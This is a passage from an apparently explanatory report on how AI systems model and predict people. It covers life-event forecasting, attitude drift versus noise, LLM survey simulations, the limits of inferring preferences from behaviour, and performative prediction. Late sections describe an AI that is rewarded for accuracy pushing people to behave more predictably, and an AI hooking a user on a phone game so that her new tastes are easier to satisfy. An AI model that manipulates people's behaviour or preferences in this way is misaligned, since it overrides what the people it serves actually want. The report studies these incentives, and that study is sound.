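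The ceiling in the table comes from a simulation of chance in human reproduction. Everyone in it acts on a fixed intention, but chance determines the month a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. The range reflects uncertainty about how many births result from contraceptive failure. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower, because real people also hesitate, separate and change their minds. More knowledge of fertility could raise it, though.

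The gap between the best models and the ceiling will be hard to close by adding more people of the same kind, because gains became small beyond about 100,000 people in the registers and 1,000 in the survey. Combining the two sources did raise F1, from 0.63 to 0.68, on the people for whom both were available. The contest took place in 2024, so newer language models might do better, but very different methods scored similarly, which suggests that missing information was the larger problem.

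Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, report more success with a 24-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the lives of about 65,000 people in a German panel survey. Given someone's history up to a random point, it predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a decision-tree method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%, so most of the gain is in timing. That is 2.4 times the best alternative's figure, although the abstract calls it a threefold improvement. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when jobs, moves and relationships change most often. LifeSentence's predictions of when a particular later event would happen were wrong by 4.2 years on average.

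### Patterns across people and within one person

All these models learn from differences between people. But an AI often needs to predict how a change will affect one person, and that effect can run in the opposite direction to the pattern across people. Suppose Ana types 80 words a minute with two errors, and Ben types 40 with six. Across people, each extra 10 words a minute goes with one fewer error. But when either of them hurries, each extra 10 words a minute adds three errors. If Ben speeds up to 50 words a minute, he will make nine errors, while a model that had learned only from the comparison between people would predict five.

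The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychology had largely overlooked the problem that findings about a population may not apply to each member. They apply only if the process is "ergodic", which for psychological data requires that everyone follows the same process and that its statistical properties stay the same over time. People meet neither condition, because they differ in temperament and change as they learn and age.

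Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus (2018) compared variation between people with variation within each person over time, using six data sets in which people had answered the same questions many times. Averages computed across people agreed fairly well with averages computed within people over time, but results varied two to four times as much within individuals as the group analyses implied. For example, a researcher who found a moderate link between worry and low mood across the group could not assume that a particular member had a link of similar strength, or any link at all.

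The obvious remedy is to estimate each pattern from one person's own history, but this takes many observations. As with the number of people in brain-scan studies, 100 independent days still leave a standard error of about 0.1 in a weak correlation. Statisticians usually combine the individual's data with the group's:

estimate = w × (person's own correlation) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = V / (V + 1/n)

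V is the variance of the true correlations between people, and 1/n is the squared standard error after n days. If the true correlations differ with a standard deviation of 0.2, V is 0.04. After 10 days, w is 0.29, so the estimate rests mostly on the group. After 100 days, w is 0.8, so it rests mostly on the person. This works only while the person's own pattern stays stable, and a person who changes quickly may never provide 100 comparable days. Even a dependable pattern within one person may not be causal. For example, deadlines may make someone sleep badly and drink more coffee on the same days, in which case removing the coffee will not help them sleep.

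### How stable people are over years

Psychologists measure how much the differences between people last by rank-order stability, the correlation between a group's scores at two times. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies of personality and adjusted the results to an interval of just under seven years. The correlation was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at about 30 and roughly 0.74 between 50 and 70. A model of an older person's traits will therefore usually stay accurate for longer than a model of a student's.

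The rank-order correlation is unaffected by any change that everyone shares. If a recession makes everyone 10 points more anxious, rank-order stability remains perfect, but every stored prediction is 10 points too low. A small new survey can correct this, as it can other errors in the average, but it cannot show which people have changed relative to the others.

Political attitudes often look much less stable than personality. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described a panel of American voters who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides on policy issues. On one issue, the role of government in housing and electric power, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been steadily changing their minds, their answers would have differed more after four years than after two. Converse concluded that a few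 people held firm opinions on the issue and the rest answered almost at random.

More recent panels also suggest that lasting change is less common than the shifts in people's answers imply. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined repeated interviews from the General Social Survey and found that each person's answers to most questions fluctuated around a settled position. Lasting changes were concentrated in public behaviour and in views on prominent issues such as gay rights.

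### Separating drift from noise

Converse's comparison needed three rounds because two can't distinguish changes in opinion from measurement error. If people's answers in two rounds correlate at 0.6, their opinions may never have changed and the question may measure them poorly, or the question may measure them perfectly and many people may have changed their minds, or both may be partly true.

The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how a third round can resolve this. Let ρ be the reliability of the question, the share of variance that is signal rather than noise. Let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true positions in rounds 1 and 2, and s₂₃ the same for rounds 2 and 3. Noise weakens every observed correlation by the factor ρ, whatever the time between rounds, while drift accumulates:

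r₁₂ = ρ s₁₂  r₂₃ = ρ s₂₃  r₁₃ = ρ s₁₂ s₂₃

Solving these equations gives

ρ = r₁₂ r₂₃ / r₁₃  s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃  s₂₃ = r₁₃ / r₁₂

If neighbouring rounds in a set of three correlate at 0.6 and the first and last at 0.5, reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and stability per interval is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The first and last rounds would correlate at 0.6 if all the instability were noise, and at 0.36 if it were all drift.

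The method assumes that reliability stays the same, that noise in one round is unrelated to noise in another, and that a person's next position depends only on the present one. It is also sensitive to sampling error. With 225 people, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. The stability estimate of 0.83 would be 0.75 if the true correlation were 0.45, and 0.92 if it were 0.55.

### How fast an old model decays

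These figures show what happens to a model that nobody updates. Suppose it begins with perfect knowledge of everyone's true position on a question. Its correlation with a new answer k intervals later is √0.72 × 0.83ᵏ, and the variance it explains is the square of that. The last two columns give its typical error as a percentage of the error from predicting the average for everyone. (All figures use the unrounded stability of 0.8333.)

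| Intervals since the last update | Correlation with a new answer | Variance explained | Error, if predictions move towards the average with age | Error, if predictions stay as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 72% | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% | 71% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 35% | 81% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 24% | 87% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 17% | 91% | 101% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 12% | 94% | 107% |

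The explained variance halves every 1.9 intervals, or about every 3.8 years if the rounds are two years apart. A real model would start lower, because no model represents a person perfectly.

An AI can avoid some of the damage by trusting its predictions less as they age. If it moves them towards the average at the right rate, an old model becomes useless but never worse than no model. If it leaves them unchanged, they become less accurate than guessing the average for everyone once the correlation between people's old and current true positions drops below one half, which happens here after 3.8 intervals. Stated probabilities need the same adjustment. A model that gave someone a 95% chance of agreeing in 2024 may have been well calibrated then, but an AI that still uses that figure in 2030 will act without asking in cases where it should ask.

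The decay may be slower than the table indicates. If answers fluctuate around a settled position, as Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions, correlations fall at first and then level off. A fourth round can test for this. Under Heise's assumptions, the correlation between the first and fourth rounds would be 0.42, and a figure nearer 0.5 would suggest that much of each person's position is permanent. These estimates also describe a population, so a single rate of decay is wrong both for people who hardly change in ten years and for those who change in a week after a diagnosis or a bereavement.

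### Keeping a model current

The most direct way to update a model is to ask again. The AI should not simply replace its old estimate with the new answer, because the answer contains noise. A standard method, the Kalman filter, moves the estimate part of the way:

new estimate = forecast + K × (answer − forecast), with K = P / (P + N)

P is the variance of the error in the forecast of the person's true position, and N is the variance of the noise in one answer. With the reliability and stability calculated above, and the question repeated once per interval, K settles at about 0.54, so the AI should move its estimate slightly more than halfway towards each new answer. Its forecasts one interval ahead then explain about 40% of the variance for as long as it keeps asking, whereas the figure for the model in the table falls to 12% after five intervals.

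The right K depends on separating drift from noise. If a person's answers varied only because of noise, each new answer would deserve less weight than the one before, because the AI would already have more evidence about a fixed position. If they varied only because of drift, only the latest answer would matter. An AI that gets the balance wrong will either mistake every passing mood for a change of mind or ignore a real change for years.

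People also drop out of studies that question them repeatedly. Sivak and colleagues knew the later outcomes of only 1,382 of the 6,877 Dutch panel members eligible for the fertility contest, mainly because the others had left the panel. The people who stop answering may be those whose lives have changed most. Asking fewer, better-chosen questions would help, since one question about plans to have a child was more useful than most of the others combined.

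Phones can collect data without requiring people to answer questions. Clemens Stachl and colleagues (2020) recorded 30 days of smartphone use by 624 volunteers, including calls, app use, music and movement. Their models predicted scores on the Big Five traits with a typical correlation of about 0.37. This result concerns stable differences between people, so it does not show that a phone can detect when one person's values change. More modestly, an AI could use phone data to decide when to ask a question. If someone stops travelling to work, the data would not show whether they have lost a job, retired or fallen ill, but the AI would have a good reason to ask. Even this requires constant monitoring, which many people would refuse.

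AI assistants can also keep notes from earlier conversations. These conversations reveal plans and events that no questionnaire covers, and in Charles's case they might have revealed the basement. But people mention whatever they need help with that day, and Mehri and colleagues found that a description of a user from one conversation was only modestly useful for simulating the same user on another task. A single remark is also noisy evidence. If an assistant records "dislikes travelling" after one missed flight and keeps the note without a date, it will treat a temporary reaction as a permanent trait. It needs to store when the person said something, how often and in what circumstances, and to give older notes less weight. It should also allow for its own influence, because people's later remarks partly reflect what it has recommended.

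### Tests of simulated people over time

Simulated people can appear to change their minds when nothing has happened, because language models usually generate words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares this with real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart. The real people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. The rate was 14.9% to 18.1% for people simulated with existing methods on a Qwen model, and 7.4% with the paper's own method. Forecasts of opinion change made with the older methods would therefore include many changes that were only the model's randomness. Matching the human rate removes this error, but it does not show that the simulation predicts which people will change.

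Models may also fail to respond to real changes in circumstances. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of people who had answered surveys throughout the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied whether the prompt included the date of the survey and what was happening at the time. This changed accuracy scores very little, with a range of 0.765 to 0.770 for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 0.784 to 0.788 for Gemma-4-31B-it. The models usually recognised the dates and events but made little use of them when predicting a particular person. Another explanation is that many of the answers depended little on the date, which would leave the models little to gain.

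The pandemic is also an easy test in one respect, because the training data of models released in 2026 includes accounts of how it went. Zhang and Ma acknowledge that a fair test of forecasting needs events from after the training data ends. To avoid waiting for such events, researchers have instructed models to disregard everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this method with nine models and 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, comparing questions settled before and after each model's training data ended. It found that the instruction was no substitute for the information being absent from the training data. Past tests in which a model "predicted" answers from years covered by its training data may therefore have overstated the model's accuracy.

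Models that lack knowledge of recent events sometimes answer questions about them anyway. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their training data ended. Gemini 2.5-Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, but the small model Gemma 3-4B declined only 13% of the time. These questions were about public events and did not involve simulating a person, but a person model could make the same mistake. If a new law or a factory closure has changed what people in a town want, the model may confidently give the answers they would have given before the change. Adding recent news to the prompt would supply the missing facts, though Zhang and Ma's results give some reason to doubt that the model would apply them correctly to each resident.

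Yearly surveys that continue past the end of a model's training data provide a better test. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025, and includes GPT-3.5-turbo because its training data end in 2021. If simulated answers match the real ones up to 2021 and then diverge, the model had probably learned the earlier results or conditions and could not predict the later ones. If the simulated answers hardly vary from year to year, the model is insensitive to time. The published survey results are only percentages, so they can test predictions about the profession but not about individual members.

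*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of following individuals. The researchers used an American panel that questioned the same people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019, and had language models predict each person's 2019 answers from the earlier rounds. In a set of 85 small models, those trained with more computing power assigned higher probabilities to the real answers. But when the researchers extended the analysis to 35 larger models of up to 70 billion parameters, accuracy at forecasting these later answers rose more slowly than accuracy on most opinion and behaviour tasks. The study did not include the largest models of 2026, so the result describes a trend rather than the current limit.

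Drift and noise may explain part of this slow improvement. After an eight-year gap, each answer partly reflects noise and events that nobody had recorded in 2011, and a larger model has no more information about either. A useful baseline would be the person's own last answer, moved towards the average by the amount that Heise's formulas imply, which a designer can calculate from three rounds of a survey. A language model has to beat this baseline to show that it has learned something about how people change, and not just that they mostly stay the same.

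## What can be proved about inferring and predicting minds

Better data and larger models can reduce many of the errors found in tests of person models. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked which errors would remain even with perfect data. Their proofs start from assumptions about how people choose, so a designer has to check those assumptions before relying on the conclusions.

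### One record of behaviour, many possible preferences

Tom smokes a cigarette after lunch every day, and an AI that has watched him for years predicts this perfectly. To help him, it also has to know whether he wants to smoke. His behaviour fits several answers:

| How Tom turns wants into actions | What he wants | What he does | How an AI would serve him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He does what he wants most | To smoke | Smokes | Buy him cigarettes |
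| He gives in to cravings | To quit | Smokes | Help him quit |
| He does the opposite of what he wants | Not to smoke | Smokes | Hide the cigarettes |
| He follows a fixed routine | Nothing in particular | Smokes | Leave him alone |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those numbers into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If π stands for what the person would do in every situation, a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour when

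p(R) = π

Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple pairs that fit everyone:

- a planner that produces π regardless, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
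- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

Every sensible pair of planner p and reward R also has an opposite. The planner −p treats each reward as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, which means that a person who pursues R with ordinary human failings behaves exactly like one who wants the reverse and systematically fails to get it.

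Watching the person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. If someone always chose perfectly, an observer could work out nearly everything about their preferences by seeing them in enough different situations. But if the AI knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. A model could therefore predict all of a person's answers and acts correctly without settling what would be good for them or what they would endorse.

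### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. If someone has found the shortest program that produces a pair fitting Tom's behaviour π, a few more instructions can run that program to get π, then attach a reward of zero. The resulting pair is absurd, but its program is hardly longer than the shortest one. Turning any pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what Tom wants from the reverse.

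Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. A designer could ban the three absurd pairs, but mixtures of them would remain, such as one that treats Tom as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible account of someone's biases has to specify how strong each one is and how that strength varies. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as mistakes.

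That argument is weaker than the proof. The sensible pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. The same reasoning would also undermine physics, because a "law" that lists everything that has ever happened fits the evidence perfectly. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, it would be only a few instructions shorter than its opposite, and the choice of programming language could reverse that order.

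### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In Tom's case, someone might assume that a calm statement of regret is better evidence of what he wants than a craving is. With that assumption and a record of what he says the next morning, the second row of the table becomes the best explanation.

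Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, that would suggest she wanted money. But the observer would have to recognise which process in her brain is an estimate of the cards, which again requires assumptions.

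A language model may have learned many such assumptions from human writing. But GPT-4o, like human observers, interpreted people's choices much as if they were rational, though the choices often are not. The shared assumptions may therefore rule out the absurd pairs but still be somewhat wrong about how people choose.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Misspecification is a wrong assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. Researchers study its effects in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from someone's actions. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational:

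P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

Better actions are more likely, and a higher β means that the person picks the best one more consistently.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can cause an enormous error in the reward inferred from it. In a version of the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown quantity θ, also between 0 and 1, measures how much they like high numbers. The AI sees the person pick 0.9 and concludes that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times likelier than the model assumes to pick a number within a trillionth-wide interval around 0.9. They would still do so less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet anyone who knew about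 this quirk would conclude from the 0.9 that θ is below 0.001.

This quirk sits exactly where the AI happened to look, which is unlikely in real life. Hong and colleagues therefore also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities differ from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. If a better model halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error also halves, so the limit on the error falls by about 29%.

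The result requires behaviour to change smoothly and consistently with the reward. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate more must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. The condition held well enough in their simulations, including those of people who overestimated their control over events, undervalued the future, or were still learning a task. They also recorded ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft, and the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the participants' behaviour improved.

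These tests were easy because the AI had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and because the researchers combined the ten people into one average player. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that an AI can infer everything one individual wants.

Errors about what a person could see or consider may be especially harmful. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested an AI on simulated people with different biases. It reports that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the AI's inferences far more than the differences between biases did when the AI knew which bias a person had. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An AI that assumes they considered both will conclude that they don't value the larger reward much.

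*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging and is in effect unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. An AI that does not account for this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the AI attributes to the person the worst possible choice for their true reward, and so infers something close to the opposite of what they want. Asking people which options they considered may not prevent this, since they often do not notice what draws their attention.

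### A stricter test of sensitivity

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Under that measure, multiplying every reward by 100 counts as a large change even though the person's preferences stay the same. Flipping the sign of very small rewards counts as a tiny change, but it reverses every preference. They instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order, and up to 1 when they do not.

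By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including noisy rationality, is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour. This is partly because someone with very weak preferences chooses almost at random. If they pick one option 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%, a small error in those figures reverses the inferred preference. Mistaking such a weak preference may do little harm, but the proof also covers reward functions with a fixed overall size. The part that affects behaviour may still be small in these functions, because much of the reward can consist of terms that cancel out.

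Any error in the assumed rate at which a person discounts the future, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large. Suppose a woman values a reward one year away at 90% of the same reward today. She is considering a course that takes effort she rates at −899 points and brings a benefit of 1,000 points a year later, which is worth 900 to her today. She would gain only 1 point, so she is nearly indifferent. An AI that assumes 91% values the benefit at 910 and infers from her near-indifference that she rates the effort at −909. If someone then offers her an immediate reward worth 904 points for the same effort, she will accept, but the AI will predict that she refuses.

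With costs and benefits a thousand times larger, an error a thousand times smaller would have the same effect. The theorem allows such large costs and benefits that cancel out, so no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the effects of a person's actions. They suggest that a designer might avoid some of these problems by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

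An error in β does no harm by their measure, because it only scales all of a person's rewards by the same factor. But it matters a great deal for an AI that adds up rewards across people. Someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time prefers A by 10 points if β is 0.1, and by 20 points if β is 0.05. An AI that uses half the true β for one person therefore doubles that person's influence on the total.

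The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that error in the inferred preferences stays proportionate to error in the model of human choice if behaviour is smooth and only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate show that this need not hold in general, and they doubt that most real cases have a single best-fitting reward function. Nobody has shown which result better describes a whole person, so a designer cannot assume that a slightly wrong model of human choice will give only slightly wrong preferences.

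### Bounds on behaviour in changed conditions

An AI that knows what someone wants may still not know what they will do when conditions change, because that also depends on what they believe. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can infer from past behaviour in this case. They wrote about predicting AI systems, but the same problem arises in predicting people. They assume that the agent does what it believes is best and is right about the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. They also assume that the observer has complete data on those conditions and knows the agent's goal, but not its beliefs about how the world works.

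In their example, a medical AI chooses between two drugs, A and B. Suppose that 40% of patients have good blood pressure, and that among these patients A works for half and B works for all. Now everyone starts taking another medicine that makes their blood pressure good. It seems obvious that the medical AI will prefer B. But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either drug with good blood pressure, so the data leave a wide range of possible beliefs:

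| | Lowest success rate that fits the data | Highest success rate that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20% | 80% |
| Drug B | 40% | 100% |
| Advantage of B over A | −40 points | +80 points |

The medical AI may believe that drug B is much better than drug A, or that A is much better than B. Both beliefs fit everything it has done so far, so no amount of data from the old conditions will show which drug it would choose under new ones.

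Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if the data rule out at least one choice, and "strongly predictable" if they rule out all but one. In simple cases like this one, the observer can rule out the worse drug only if

q × (difference in success rates) > 1 − q

where q is the share of past cases that already had the new conditions. With a difference of 50 percentage points, q must be more than two-thirds. If an AI is considering an action unlike anything in its records, q is close to zero, and past behaviour alone rules out nothing.

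People sometimes act against their own judgement and are sometimes wrong about familiar things, so the possible range for them is at least as wide. The paper also proves that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone whether an agent regards its decisions as fair or harmful. A model of a person that has to predict moral judgements would need other evidence, such as what the person says.

A designer can narrow the range by adding assumptions, for example that a customer's reaction to prices will stay the same when delivery times change, and can test these assumptions with a small trial.

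*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide range of long-term goals must contain a model of the world, at least if it can observe its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the model an observer can recover from an agent that acts partly at random is less accurate. The original proof shows that the model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan, nor what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

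### Predictions that a person can defy

People react to what others expect of them, but the results so far assume that predicting people doesn't change them. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and proves the agent wrong.

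Scriven then considers someone who wants above all to avoid doing what a predictor expects. If the predictor announces that she will turn her head left, she turns it right. Keeping the prediction secret does not help if she knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out the prediction herself. Suppose the predictor's information implied a correct prediction that she would choose option A. She could derive the same prediction and would then choose something else, so the prediction would be false, which contradicts the assumption.

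Her choice can still have ordinary causes, and an observer may be able to explain it fully afterwards. Scriven argues that this does not guarantee the observer could have predicted it. Telling the predictor that she is contrary does not help either, since she can take that into account too.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's proof has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the person being predicted can both finish their calculations. They see no reason to believe this. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, including any calculation she makes about the prediction, and she has to reproduce the predictor's calculation, including the part about her. The more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. If only one finishes, the prediction succeeds if it is the predictor and fails if it is the person.

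Scriven cannot avoid this problem by giving the person trying to escape prediction unlimited time, because if the predictor also had unlimited time, both would calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson conclude that for every predictor there could be someone able to escape its predictions, but that nobody is unpredictable to every possible predictor.

Their reply does not apply to announced predictions, because a contrary person can defy those without calculating anything. An AI that consults models of people therefore faces a conflict between keeping its predictions secret and letting people correct them. If the AI is fast, it can keep its predictions secret, and most people could not calculate them. If it shows people the predictions so that they can correct its mistakes, some may change their behaviour in response. Few people care most about being unpredictable, but many, like the driver,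 would reconsider.

### Public predictions that come true

An AI can sometimes allow for the reaction. Let f(p) be the probability that a person does something after the AI announces a probability of p. The announcement is correct if

f(p) = p

Suppose the person reverses whatever probability the AI announces, so that f(p) = 1 − p. If the AI announces 70%, the true probability becomes 30%, but if it announces 50%, the true probability is also 50%. Scriven argued that a contrary person can falsify statistical predictions just as easily, by doing something (100 − r)% of the time when the prediction is r%. This fails when r is 50, because the person then does it as often as predicted.

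In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that correct public predictions exist under much more general conditions. For a single probability, f only has to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. Since f(p) cannot be below p at p = 0 or above p at p = 1, the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1. Herbert Simon used the same idea to argue that pollsters could publish correct election forecasts even if voters react to them.

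Scriven objected that real reactions to a forecast can jump. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but supporters who make up 5% of voters desert her whenever a forecast predicts she will win. She then gets 47% after a forecast above 50% and 52% after any other forecast, so no published forecast can be correct. If only 1% of voters would desert her, a forecast of 51% would be correct. A contrary individual can produce the same kind of jump by always acting when the announced probability that they will act is 50% or less, and never acting when it is higher.

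A correct announcement may also be useless. A 50% forecast for a yes-or-no choice gives no indication of what the person will do, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

There can also be several correct announcements. For example, if residents go to a meeting only when they expect a good turnout, predictions of 10% and 90% attendance could each come true if the AI announced them. The AI can't use accuracy to choose between them, but its choice determines whether the meeting succeeds.

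### Models that change the people they predict

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. A model is performative when using it changes the data it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model on new data, but the retrained model changes people's behaviour again.

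Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people react weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth. With a single probability, "weakly enough" means that raising the prediction by one percentage point changes the rate of the behaviour by less than one point. Suppose f(p) is the rate that results when the AI predicts p. If f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, an AI that starts at 80% and keeps adopting the last observed rate will move to 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, and will settle at about 53%. If f(p) = 1 − p, it will alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although a prediction of 50% would have been correct.

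A model that has settled predicts well in the conditions it has created, but another model might make fewer errors by creating different conditions. Suppose people tend to follow the prediction, so that when the announced probability is p, a person acts with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The error is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the person acts and 0 if not.

| Announced probability | People who then act | Average squared error |
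|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the largest error of the three. Announcing 0% or 100% misstates the probability, but it makes people behave more alike, so they are easier to predict. A designer who rewards an AI for accuracy may therefore reward it for making people more predictable.

An AI could also change what people want. Suppose Nadia loves live music, but tickets are hard to find, so the AI can satisfy her tastes only to a level of 20 out of 100. If it first gets her hooked on a phone game, it can satisfy her new tastes to a level of 90, but her old ones only to 15. The AI should leave her tastes alone if it is judged by her old ones, but change them if it is judged by the tastes she has at the time.

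Armstrong and Mindermann show that uncertainty about which tastes count can be enough to tip the decision. If the AI gives her new tastes a weight of ε, getting her hooked is worth

ε × 90 + (1 − ε) × 15

With ε at only 10%, this comes to 22.5, which is better than 20. The AI can also choose which new tastes to create, so it can look for those that are easiest to satisfy. Nadia's later behaviour will not show that anything went wrong, because she would play the game every evening whether she loved it or the AI had overridden her real wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. Recommender systems, which learn from what people click on, face the same difficulty.

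In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways to define an AI's goal when it can influence people's preferences. They found that each either encouraged influence that people would not want or made the AI too cautious to be useful. For instance, an AI that always served Nadia's original tastes would keep buying concert tickets after she came to prefer quiet evenings for reasons of her own.

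A designer might try to allow natural changes of taste and forbid those that the AI causes. The AI would need an estimate of how Nadia's tastes would have developed without it. Nobody can observe that once the AI has acted. The designer could withhold the AI from a randomly chosen group of people and follow their tastes. This would show how the AI changes people on average, but not how it has changed Nadia.

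## Whether errors average out across large populations

An AI that chooses one action for a million people may not need to be right about each of them, because when it adds up predicted ratings, an overestimate for one person can cancel an underestimate for another. Errors cancel only when they differ from person to person, and predictions from one language model are often wrong in the same direction. Language models do already predict some averages well, including the average effects of many experiments.

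### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment of this kind, some participants read a message about a topic such as vaccines, and researchers compare their opinions with those of participants who did not. The team gave profiles of imaginary participants to GPT-4 and had it answer as each one. They predicted a message's effect by subtracting the average simulated answer without the message from the average with it.

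The published study covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. An earlier version covered 476 treatments, and Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports that GPT-4's predictions in that version correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. It did about as well on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, so it was not just repeating known results.

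GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. GPT-4's predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Correlations were lower for a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still matched those of experts' pooled predictions. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in how demographic groups responded.

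Doubling every predicted effect leaves the correlation with the actual effects unchanged, so an AI could still pick the most effective message. But it might misjudge whether that message was worth its cost, for example by predicting a gain of 12 points when the actual gain would be 6.

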